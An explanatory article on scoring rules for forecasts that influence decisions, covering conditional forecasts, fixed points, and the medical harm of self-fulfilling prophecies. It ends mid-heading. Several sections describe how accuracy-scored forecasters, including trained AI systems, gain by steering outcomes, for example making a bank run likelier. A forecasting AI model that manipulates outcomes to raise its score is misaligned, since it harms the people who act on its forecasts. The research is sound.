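# Acting on forecasts that influence the decision: which predictions a decision maker can rely on

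## The setting: a forecast, a decision and one observed outcome

People choosing between actions often ask someone better informed what each action would lead to, and then act on the answer. Such forecasts describe possible futures and also help determine which one comes about. Decision theorists and game theorists study how to pay for these forecasts and when to rely on them. Their work grew out of an older literature, begun by meteorologists and statisticians, on rewarding forecasters for accuracy.

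*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a company deciding whether to invest in solar or wind energy. Either investment ends in a profit or a loss. The company asks an expert how likely each investment is to make a profit, and the expert answers 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. If the company believes these numbers and cares only about making a profit, it invests in solar.

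The company first sets a rule for choosing an investment based on the forecasts and a rule for paying the forecaster, who knows both rules before reporting. The forecaster then reports a probability of profit for each of the two investments. The company makes one of them and sees whether that investment produces a profit or a loss. It then pays the forecaster an amount that depends on the report, the investment made and the result.

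Suppose the company invests in solar and makes a profit. One profit cannot establish that the chance was 2/3, but it is some evidence about that figure, because profits come more often when the chance of them is high, and a payment formula can use that evidence. The company sees no evidence about the 2/5 forecast for wind. It would have invested in solar and seen the same profit if the forecaster had said 1/10 for wind, or if the forecast had stayed at 2/5 but the true chance had been 9/10.

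*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives a television example. A network asks how likely each of two new shows is to draw ten million viewers, but it has only one slot to fill, so it never observes how many viewers the rejected show would have drawn. Repeating this every season does not solve the problem by itself, because a network that always airs the show with the better forecast never learns whether the poor forecasts were accurate.

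### Terms and notation

The *forecaster* reports probabilities to the *decision maker* and is paid for them. (Many papers call these two the "expert" and the "principal".) The decision maker then chooses exactly one *action* from a finite set, and exactly one *outcome* occurs from a finite set of results that matter to the decision maker. Chen and Kash point out that this setup also covers a decision maker who cares about the action itself, since "profit from solar" and "profit from wind" can count as different outcomes.

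A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if the decision maker takes a particular action, usually with one probability for each action. Climate projections under several emissions scenarios are an example. An *unconditional forecast* gives a single probability without specifying an action, so the forecaster has to guess what the decision maker will do. For the energy company, the chance of profit is 2/3 if it will choose solar, 2/5 if it will choose wind, and 8/15 if it will toss a fair coin to decide. This guess is difficult to make when the decision depends on the forecast.

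A *decision rule* maps the reported forecasts to an action, or to a probability of taking each action. Under the *max rule*, the decision maker takes the action whose reported forecast they like best. With two outcomes, success and failure, this is the action with the highest reported chance of success. With more than two, the decision maker assigns a utility to each outcome and takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the report. A decision rule has *full support* if every action has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the forecaster reports. A *scoring rule* is a formula that sets the forecaster's payment based on the report and the observed outcome.

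| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a, o | an action; an outcome (with two outcomes, 1 is success and 0 is failure) |
| pₐ(o) | the probability the forecaster really gives to outcome o if the decision maker takes action a |
| rₐ(o) | the probability the forecaster reports for the same thing |
| p, r | all of the forecaster's beliefs; all of its reports |
| u(o) | the decision maker's utility from outcome o |
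| D(r, a) | the probability with which the decision rule takes action a after report r |
| S(r, a, o) | the forecaster's pay after report r, action a and outcome o |
| G(p) | the truthful expected score: what a forecaster with belief p expects to earn by reporting p |

With two outcomes, pₐ and rₐ on their own stand for the chance of success, and where there is no choice of action the subscript and the a drop out. In this notation a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects to earn

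Σₐ D(r, a) Σₒ pₐ(o) S(r, a, o).

Each term multiplies the chance that a given action and outcome occur together by the pay for that combination. Under the max rule, D(r, a) is zero for every action except one. If the company chooses solar based on the report, the forecaster's belief about wind drops out of the sum. The number it reported for wind can still affect its pay, because that number helped determine which D(r, a) equals one, but no outcome will show whether the number was accurate.

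Chen and Kash assume that the forecaster is risk neutral and cares only about its pay, so it has no preference among the actions. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier observes that most of the theory of scoring rules relies on the same assumption. This is restrictive, because consultants often have a stake in what their clients decide. Chen and colleagues also assume that the forecaster already holds its beliefs and need not spend anything to form them.

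### Paying for honesty when the forecast changes nothing

In the case without a decision, the company has already committed to solar and only wants to know its chance of a profit. The forecaster believes this chance is p = 2/3 and may report any probability r between 0 and 1.

An obvious scheme pays the forecaster the probability it gave to the actual result, which is r if the company makes a profit and 1 − r if it makes a loss. A forecaster who believes the probability of a profit is 2/3 then expects (2/3)r + (1/3)(1 − r), or 1/3 + r/3. This is highest at r = 1, so the forecaster does best to report that a profit is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the same linear formula also fails for forecasts of continuous quantities, because it rewards forecasters for overstating how likely their most likely values are.

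The *quadratic rule* repairs this by squaring the error. It goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, the first person to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. In a convenient form it pays

S(r, 1) = 1 − (1 − r)² after a success, and S(r, 0) = 1 − r² after a failure.

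A forecaster with belief p weights these by p and 1 − p. Multiplying out gives

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. With p = 2/3, a truthful report averages 7/9, or about 0.778, while a report of 9/10 averages about 0.723.

The *logarithmic rule*, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, pays log r after a success and log(1 − r) after a failure. Frongillo and Waggoner give a short proof in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that honest reporting maximizes expected pay. A forecaster who believes p but reports r gives up expected pay equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, which is never negative and is zero only when they coincide. A forecaster who gives probability zero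 to something that then happens loses an infinite amount, so Chen and colleagues leave the rule out of their analysis.

Both rules extend to any number of outcomes. The logarithmic rule gives a score of log r(o), where r(o) is the probability reported for the outcome o that occurred. The quadratic rule gives 2r(o) minus the sum of the squares of the reported probabilities, which for two outcomes is twice the formula above, minus one. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open ranks its members by the quadratic score and Metaculus by the logarithmic score.

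A payment scheme is *strictly proper* if only the truthful report maximises expected pay. It is *proper* if the truthful report maximises expected pay but other reports may do equally well. A flat fee of $5 is proper, as Chen and colleagues remark, but gives forecasters no reason to be accurate. A less trivial example is the zero-one rule, which pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an outcome has probability 2/3 can report 9/10 without reducing their expected pay.

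Here a score is a payment to the forecaster, so higher is better, whereas much recent statistical work writes scores as penalties to minimise. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, leaves it proper. Waghmare and Ziegel treat rules that differ only in these ways as equivalent, which they are as long as the forecaster does not influence the outcome.

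### The convex curve behind every proper rule

The quadratic and logarithmic rules belong to a large family, and one kind of graph describes every member. It plots the forecaster's expected pay against its belief p. For any fixed report r, expected pay is pS(r, 1) + (1 − p)S(r, 0), which is a straight line in p. A forecaster who maximizes expected pay picks the report whose line is highest at its belief. Under a proper rule, that is the truthful report. The truthful expected score G is therefore the upper edge of all these lines, which is always convex, meaning that it never bends downward.

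The construction also runs in reverse. Draw any convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1, and let the forecaster's report r select the tangent to the curve at r. Pay the height of that tangent at the right-hand end after a success and its height at the left-hand end after a failure:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r), S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

A forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected score of G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no report has an expected score above G(p), and reporting r = p achieves exactly G(p). If G is *strictly* convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so reporting p is the only way to get the highest expected score.

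For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which is a shallow convex curve. Its tangent at p = 9/10 touches the curve at height 0.91 and has slope 0.8. At p = 2/3 the tangent's height is 0.723, the value already found for the exaggerated report. The logarithmic rule has G(p) = p log p + (1 − p)log(1 − p). The zero-one rule has G(p) equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. This graph is two straight segments that meet at a corner, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

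With more than two outcomes the curve becomes a convex function on the set of all probability distributions, and the formula reads

S(r, o) = G(r) − Σₒ′ r(o′)G′ₒ′(r) + G′ₒ(r),

where G′(r) is a subgradient: the gradient where G is smooth, and any supporting slope where it has a corner. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated the characterisation in 1956. The statistician Leonard Savage built on it in 1971, and in the same year Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised it with the tools of convex analysis. The version now in general use is Gneiting and Raftery's. It says that a scoring rule is proper if and only if it comes from a convex function in this way, and strictly proper if and only if the function is strictly convex. (They assume that pay is finite except, possibly, when something occurs that the forecaster had declared impossible.)

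### Some beliefs earn more than others

Under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of its belief, so it cannot be the same for every belief. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is 0.75 if the forecaster believes the probability of success is 1/2, 0.778 if it believes 2/3, and about 0.95 if it believes either 19/20 or 1/20. The expected score is highest near certainty, whether of success or of failure.

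The designer of the payment can tilt the curve but cannot flatten it. For example, adding one unit of pay after every success turns the quadratic rule's G into 1 + p², which rises all the way from certain failure to certain success. Truthful reporting is still optimal, and expected pay is still highest for a forecaster who is certain, in this case of success.

None of this does harm in ordinary forecasting. G(p) is the highest expected score a forecaster with belief p can get, and the forecaster gets it by reporting p honestly. A forecaster in a desert will outscore an equally good colleague in a changeable climate, but neither can change the weather. The differences matter only when comparing forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different places or seasons mix a forecaster's skill with how predictable the weather was.

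The argument requires that the chance of each outcome stay the same when the report changes. McCarthy stated this in 1956 as the fourth assumption of his paper, quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), that neither the forecaster nor the party who pays for the forecast can influence the event. The assumption is natural in his own example, which McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that came, and also takes some action whose payoff depends on the weather. The client may cancel a picnic because rain is forecast, but that doesn't change whether it rains.

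When the company chooses between solar and wind, however, its forecaster's report affects the choice, and the choice determines whether the chance of a profit is 2/3 or 2/5. Scored by the quadratic rule on whichever investment the company makes, an honest forecaster expects 0.778 if the company picks solar and 0.760 if it picks wind. The forecaster therefore has an interest in the decision, even though it doesn't care about either technology. With these numbers, it expects a higher score from solar, which is also the better investment for the company. If the chance of a profit from wind were 1/20, the forecaster would expect a higher score from wind, the worse investment, and would be tempted to misreport.

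### Three questions to ask of any forecast

Whether a decision maker can rely on a forecast depends on whether a correct forecast exists, whether the forecaster reports it, and whether acting on it gives the decision maker what it prefers. Boeken and colleagues treat these as separate questions, and note that earlier work on forecasts for decisions had conflated honest reporting with serving the decision maker's interests.

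When people react to a single forecast of an event, the forecast may have no correct value, because each possible value can provoke a reaction that makes it false. In the energy example, a correct pair of forecasts exists as long as the chance of a profit from each investment, once it is made, does not depend on what the forecaster said about it.

A dishonest report can lead to a good decision or a bad one, even when the forecast for the chosen investment is accurate. Suppose the forecaster believes that solar has a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but reports 2/3 and 1/10. The company still invests in solar, as it should, and the forecast it relies on is right. If the forecaster instead reports 1/5 for solar and 2/5 for wind, the company invests in wind, and the forecast for wind is accurate. Over a hundred such investments, the company would see about forty profits,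 as forecast, and could not tell from these results that solar would have produced about sixty-seven.

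## When one forecast changes the outcome it describes

The energy company asked for two forecasts, one for each investment, but many decision makers ask for only one. For example, a hospital may ask how likely a patient is to die, or a newspaper may ask how likely a bank is to suffer a run. If people react to the forecast in a way that changes that probability, the forecast is *performative*.

Economists have long worried that a forecast can change the outcome it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Some forecasts do defeat themselves, as when a report of light traffic draws drivers onto a road. Others fulfil themselves, as when a site predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently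 and so gets the click.

### A correct forecast is a fixed point

After a forecaster publishes the probability r for an event, the event has chance f(r) of happening. The forecast is correct if f(r) = r, meaning it still holds after people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point* of f. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because a forecaster who reports r while expecting f(r) to differ from r does not believe the report. They assume that the forecaster knows f and the decision maker does not.

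In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered Morgenstern with a short proof that a correct public forecast exists whenever f is continuous. Since f(r) is a probability, f(r) − r is at least 0 when r = 0 and at most 0 when r = 1. It is also continuous, so it must equal 0 for some r in that range, and there f(r) = r. In Simon's version, a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal unless the pencil is lifted or leaves the square. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result to more than two outcomes.

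Simon was interested in bandwagon effects, where voters switch to the candidate the forecast favours. Suppose that when the forecast gives a candidate a chance r of winning, the real chance is f(r) = 0.36 + 0.4r, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to the real chance. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the real chance, is 60%. There is never more than one fixed point when f is everywhere less steep than the diagonal, meaning that any change in the forecast changes the real chance by a smaller amount.

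Stronger reactions can produce several correct forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, where the chance of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. The bank's customers would much prefer the 10% forecast, but the definition of correctness gives no reason to choose it over the other two.

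### How a threshold removes the fixed point

The 1954 proof requires a continuous reaction, but decision makers often change their action at a threshold. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, mortality is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast r of 70% or less is too low, because the patient goes without extra care and f(r) is 0.9. A forecast above 70% is too high, because the patient gets the extra care and f(r) is 0.2. The graph of f jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 70%, so no forecast is correct.

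A forecaster paid by the quadratic rule still has a best report. It is easiest to find from the expected loss, which is one minus the expected score:

(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the outcome is.

| Reported chance of death | Extra care | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 90 | 0.58 |
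| 70% | no | 90 | 0.13 |
| 71% | yes | 20 | 0.42 |
| 90% | yes | 20 | 0.65 |

The best-scoring report is exactly 70%, the highest number that does not trigger the extra care. The risk of death is then 90%, so the report is wrong by twenty points, and seventy more patients in every hundred die than after a report of 71%. The 90% report scores worst of the four, but it is one of the two that save those lives. A forecaster who has no wish to harm patients can still get the best score by reporting 70%, because outcomes are easier to predict when the risk of death is 90% than when it is 20%. A report of 70% is as close to 90% as a forecast can come without changing the outcome.

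In this case, the hospital can't reach a better forecast by updating on its own records. When it forecasts that 90% of the patients will die, it gives them the care and 20% die. It then lowers the forecast to 20% and withholds the care, so 90% die and it raises the forecast to 90% again.

Randomising partly solves this problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always make forecasts match outcomes on average by randomising, however abruptly people react. The paper also shows that the forecaster can learn to do this from observed outcomes, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of outcomes. The 1954 papers had shown only that a correct forecast exists, not how to find one. In the intensive care unit, the forecaster could report 70% for five patients in seven and slightly above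 70% for the other two. Overall mortality would then be (5/7)(0.9) + (2/7)(0.2) = 70%.

Despite this match, a doctor who relies on the forecast for one patient learns very little from it. Among patients with a forecast of exactly 70%, nine in ten die, while among those with a forecast slightly above 70%, two in ten die. No forecasting method could pass a test that separates these groups, so any guarantee has to rest on tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

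### Why accuracy payments miss the fixed point

Proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit the correct forecast even when exactly one exists, so the problem extends beyond cases like the intensive care unit, where no forecast would be correct.

The reason lies in the convex curve G from the previous section. A forecaster who reports r now has the belief f(r), so its expected score is

G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r).

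Differentiating with respect to r gives the gain from raising the report slightly:

G″(r)(f(r) − r) + G′(r)f′(r).

At a fixed point the first term is zero, which leaves G′(r)f′(r), the slope of the truthful expected score times the influence of the forecast. If neither factor is zero, the forecaster can get a higher expected score by moving away from the fixed point. A small exaggeration lowers the expected score by an amount proportional to the square of the error, but making the outcome more predictable raises it by an amount proportional to the error itself, so for small enough exaggerations the gain is larger than the loss.

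In the election example, an honest forecaster who reports 60% has an expected loss of 0.24 under the quadratic rule. Reporting 80% minimizes the expected loss, at 0.232, even though it raises the candidate's real chance only to 68% and so is wrong by twelve points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such a change in loss into learning and steering. The learning part is the increase from 0.24 to 0.28 that the 80% report would cause if the chance stayed at 60%. The steering part is the decrease of 0.048 from moving the chance to 68%. With a slightly stronger bandwagon effect, f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, the fixed point is still 60%, but the forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting that the candidate is certain to win, when the real chance is 80%.

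In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules to prevent it in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the failure is general. For any strictly proper rule and any point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction that damps the forecast and has that point as its only fixed point, yet gives some other report a higher expected score. The reaction is so close to f(r) = r that almost every forecast is nearly self-fulfilling. The forecaster can then choose among nearly accurate reports, and picks one with a higher truthful expected score.

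They also prove that such cases are the norm. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability one no fixed point other than 0% or 100% is the best report. For an exception, the forecast's influence would have to be zero exactly at the fixed point, or the fixed point would have to be exactly at the minimum of G, which is 50% for the quadratic rule.

In the bank run example, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09 under the quadratic rule. The forecaster can reduce the expected loss to 0.054 by reporting that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run 94.6%. Among low forecasts, the best is about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078. A newspaper that pays its forecaster by this rule would therefore reward the forecaster for making a bank run very likely.

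### How wrong the best report can be

A decision maker may be able to live with a small error. For two outcomes, setting the derivative above to zero gives the error of the best report, when that report lies strictly between 0 and 1:

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r).

The error is large when the forecast has a strong influence, when the truthful expected score is steep, and when G has little curvature, so that misreporting loses little score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general bound of this form for any number of outcomes. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the error is at most the largest slope of f times the distance between the report and 50%. If each point in the forecast changes the real chance by at most 0.2 points, the report is off by at most ten points.

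A report can be much farther from the fixed point than from the real chance it leads to. Where f is nearly as steep as the diagonal, there is no useful bound on the report's distance from the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the only fixed point is 80%, but a forecast of zero leads to a real chance of 2.4%. Zero is the best report under the quadratic rule, even though it is 80 percentage points from the only forecast that would be correct. A decision maker who checked such forecasts against outcomes would find little error.

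With two outcomes, the designer of the payment can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve whose curvature is large relative to its slope. For the exponential G(r) = e^(Kr), G′/G″ equals 1/K everywhere. If the slope of f is at most 0.4, K = 40 keeps the error within one percentage point.

The exponential rule rewards accuracy very unevenly. With K = 40, a given misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score nearly 800 times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another, and that an AI model trained on such a score might forecast badly wherever errors barely lowered its score. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error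 shrinks. The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a strong incentive to favor some fixed points over others. The expected score for a truthful forecast rises with r, so of the three correct forecasts for the bank, a 90% chance of a run scores highest.

With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. For a given limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and when the influence is small, this error is at least proportional to it. With three outcomes, G is a surface over a triangle of possible forecasts. For its curvature to be large compared with its slope in every direction, its contour lines would have to bend sharply everywhere, which only very small contours can do. A contour long enough to cross the triangle has stretches that are too straight, and along these the forecaster can misreport with little loss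 in expected score.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the quadratic rule and a thousand randomly generated linear reactions, 948 of which gave a result in time. On average, the best report was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. The reactions were arbitrary and not modelled on any real audience, so the results show only that sizeable errors can occur without a contrived example.

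### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Everything so far has assumed a forecaster that accounts for its own influence. A forecaster that ignores its influence behaves quite differently. The distinction comes from a 2020 machine learning paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, which named the field "performative prediction".

A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest expected score when each possible forecast r is scored against f(r), the chance that r would cause. A forecast r* is *performatively stable* if it has the highest expected score when the chance is held at f(r*). Under a strictly proper rule, the best report against a given chance is that chance, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f. In the election example, 60% is stable and 80% is optimal. In the intensive care unit example, 70% is optimal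 and no forecast is stable.

The 2020 paper studied models that make many forecasts at once from data about individuals. It showed that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves. With one probability and the quadratic rule, retraining replaces r with f(r), and it converges when the slope of f stays below 1. In the election example, a first forecast of 90% leads to 72%, then 64.8%, then 61.9%, with the distance to 60% shrinking by the same factor each time. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%.

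Whether a trained system moves towards a stable forecast (a fixed point) or an optimal one depends on how it learns. Treutlein and Hudson compare several methods in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. If training adjusts each forecast towards the outcome that followed, and treats that outcome as given, it leads towards fixed points under suitable conditions. If training instead tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well, the scores include the forecasts' effects on the world, so the system learns to influence outcomes in ways that raise its score. Treutlein and Hudson also show that a market price comes close to a fixed point when each trader is small, though traders may refuse to trade if any price would lead to an outcome that made it wrong.

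Treutlein and Hudson consider the fixed-point methods safer because their forecasts are honest and nothing selects among the fixed points to serve a purpose. This is only partly reassuring, because in the bank example the starting guess determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

Perdomo (2025) warns that forecasts that match outcomes by his standard, though also stable, can explain none of the variation in outcomes and can have the highest expected loss of any available forecast. For example, if an event's chance always equals the forecast, a forecast of 50% is correct but has an expected loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally correct and have no loss. Someone who saw only the data produced by the 50% forecast would conclude that the event was inherently random.

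Choosing optimality over stability makes the outcome more predictable, but whether that is an improvement depends on what the outcome is. A forecaster who steers the probability of a disease outbreak towards zero and one who steers it towards certainty both get perfect scores, although the first helps everyone and the second does great harm.

### No scoring rule works for every reaction

The exponential rule works only if the designer knows a limit on how sharply people react to the forecast. Without one, the usual scoring rules can give a false forecast a higher score than a correct one, even in a simple case. Suppose the chance of an event is 95% if the forecast is exactly 90%, and 50% after any other forecast. The only correct forecast is 50%, but under the quadratic rule it scores 0.75 on average, while the false forecast of 90% scores 0.95.

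Boeken and colleagues turn this idea into an impossibility theorem for conditional forecasts, under the same condition that guarantees a correct forecast in the energy example. The theorem covers any scoring rule under which a false forecast of an easily predicted outcome can score higher than a correct forecast of a harder one, though lower than a correct forecast of the easy one. No such rule makes correct forecasts optimal for every way the decision maker might react. To prove this, they construct a decision maker who takes the action with the easily predicted outcome only after hearing one particular false forecast for that action. A similar construction works when the decision maker chooses at random and gives every action some chance, as long as the score does not depend on those chances.

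A decision maker who reacted like this would be very odd, and the theorem does not rule out good payment schemes when everyone knows the decision rule in advance. But it does mean that nobody can trust an ordinary scoring rule without knowing something about how people will use the forecast.

Boeken and colleagues also propose a remedy. The forecaster's incentive to steer the outcome comes entirely from the part of the expected loss that measures how unpredictable the outcome is. They therefore suggest penalizing the forecaster only for the other part, the *divergence*, which is the squared error between the forecast and the real probabilities.

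The decision maker doesn't know the real probability, but can estimate the divergence from several outcomes that follow the same forecast. With n outcomes, of which a fraction q̂ are successes, the estimate is

(q̂ − r)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1).

Subtracting the second part corrects for the random error in q̂, so the estimate averages exactly (f(r) − r)². With two outcomes y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0, the formula reduces to (r − y₁)(r − y₂), the product of the two errors. Because the outcomes are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, each of which is r − f(r). In the election example, a forecaster scored this way would have an expected penalty of 0 for reporting 60% and 0.0144 for reporting 80%.

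The method needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, or at least two for each action if the forecasts are conditional. A hospital with many similar patients can supply them, but an election can't because it happens only once. More outcomes make the charge vary less, though two are enough to make honesty optimal for a forecaster who cares only about average pay.

This payment also works only if a correct forecast exists. In the intensive care unit, no forecast is correct, and a report of 70% has the smallest divergence, 0.04. This payment too would therefore lead the forecaster to report 70%, and the patients would get no extra care. When several forecasts are correct, as with the bank, they all have a divergence of zero, so the payment gives the forecaster no reason to choose the one that people would prefer.

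### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast that is correct, or at least passes the checks that its users apply, may still lead to a worse outcome than having no forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with the better forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

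A hypothetical example shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and that with treatment 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive six months. Without treatment, only 30% of the fast group survive. Medical researchers often judge a model by its *discrimination*, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. Discrimination is 0.60 when both groups are treated and rises to 0.70 when the fast group no longer is, because the gap in survival between the groups widens. The model therefore appears to have improved, although 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months.

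A check of *calibration*, which compares forecast probabilities with actual frequencies, would reveal a change, because the model forecast 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% survived. But if the centre then retrained the model on the new records, the forecast for that group would become 30%, the centre would keep withholding treatment, and 30% would survive. The forecast would then be a fixed point, correct by every measure in this section, but the patients would be no better off.

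van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. They consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose forecast exceeds a threshold. A model that was calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after the change only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or it makes no difference to them. A forecast that improves treatment must therefore become inaccurate. In the intensive care unit, a forecast of 90% brings mortality down to 20%, and an auditor who looked only at accuracy would recommend withdrawing it.

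The proofs cover a simple setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. In simulations of that setting, some models were harmful even though their discrimination improved, and this did not require extreme treatment effects. The proofs and simulations don't measure how often hospitals use such models.

Two recent medical papers describe how the problem could become entrenched. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies patients with a forecast survival below 10% a form of life support that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Survival among these patients might then fall, and if the technology improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced,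 and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Reducing the weight leaves less data to learn from, and looking for such patients works only if some doctors ignored the model.

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the others. This measures directly whether using the forecast helps. They also recommend building models that forecast what would happen to a patient under a given treatment, in place of a single forecast that silently assumes whatever treatment patients used to get.

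## Forecasts for each action, and whether they describe its effect

In the intensive care example, no single forecast of a patient's death could be correct, because the patient's care depended on the number the forecaster gave. The problem disappears if the hospital asks for two forecasts. The forecaster reports a 90% chance of death without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. Both forecasts are correct, since 20% of these patients die when the hospital gives the care, and 90% would have died if it had not. The report still influences who lives, but only through the choice of treatment, which each forecast takes as given. Hudson recommends conditional forecasts because a forecast changes the outcome through the reaction to it, so a forecast that assumes a particular reaction has no other way to affect the outcome it predicts.

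Epidemic forecasters face the same difficulty, since a forecast of many Covid cases can lead a government to impose the distancing that prevents them. Boeken and colleagues mention one team that avoided this problem by forecasting only a short time ahead, before new measures could have much effect. Forecasters can also solve it by making one forecast with distancing and one without, and these forecasts can extend further ahead.

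### When a correct forecast is sure to exist

Boeken and colleagues prove exactly when this works. They draw the situation as a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. In the hospital's diagram, one arrow runs from the forecast to the treatment and another from the treatment to survival. The theorem relies on a test called *d-separation*, which checks whether information can pass between two variables along any route in the diagram once a third variable is known. No information can pass between the forecast and survival once the treatment is known, so someone who already knows that a patient got the extra care learns nothing more about the patient's chances from the forecast.

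The theorem says that, for any given diagram, the following statements stand or fall together:

- The forecast and the outcome are d-separated given the action.
- In every system that fits the diagram, the chance of the outcome after each action is the same whatever the forecaster reported. Boeken and colleagues call this *forecast invariance*.
- Every system that fits the diagram has a correct set of conditional forecasts.

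The result doesn't change if forecasts need to be correct only for the actions that might be taken after the report. Forecast invariance also leaves only one correct set of forecasts, so it rules out cases like the newspaper's, where a forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run could be correct. When a diagram fails the test, at least one system that fits it has no correct forecast, but others may have one, as in the election example.

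Having a separate forecast for each action is not enough to pass the test. Suppose the newspaper forecasts the chance of a run if the central bank lends the troubled bank money, and the chance if it doesn't. Depositors also read the newspaper, so the forecast affects how many of them withdraw their savings, even when the central bank's action is known. There may again be several correct forecasts, or none.

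### Lists of actions that leave too much open

A forecast can also regain its influence on the outcome when the decision maker describes the actions too loosely. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how lunch would turn out at each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap, which they then don't enjoy.

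Suppose the professor has an 80% chance of enjoying the best dish at one restaurant and a 10% chance of enjoying the cheapest, and orders the best dish only if the forecast for that restaurant is above 50%. Forecasts of 80% and 10% are then both correct. Under the quadratic rule, their expected losses are 0.16 and 0.09, respectively, so if the professor is going there anyway, a forecaster paid for accuracy does best to forecast 10%.

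The remedy is to ask about each dish at each restaurant. Hudson notes that any finer division of the actions reduces the forecast's influence, but the list can become very long. With competing forecasters, the decision maker can search a long list by asking only a few questions. At the hospital, the forecast can likewise influence what "extra care" involves if the term covers anything from an additional check each night to a nurse at the bedside, and the doctors decide which after seeing the forecast.

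### A correct forecast that misleads

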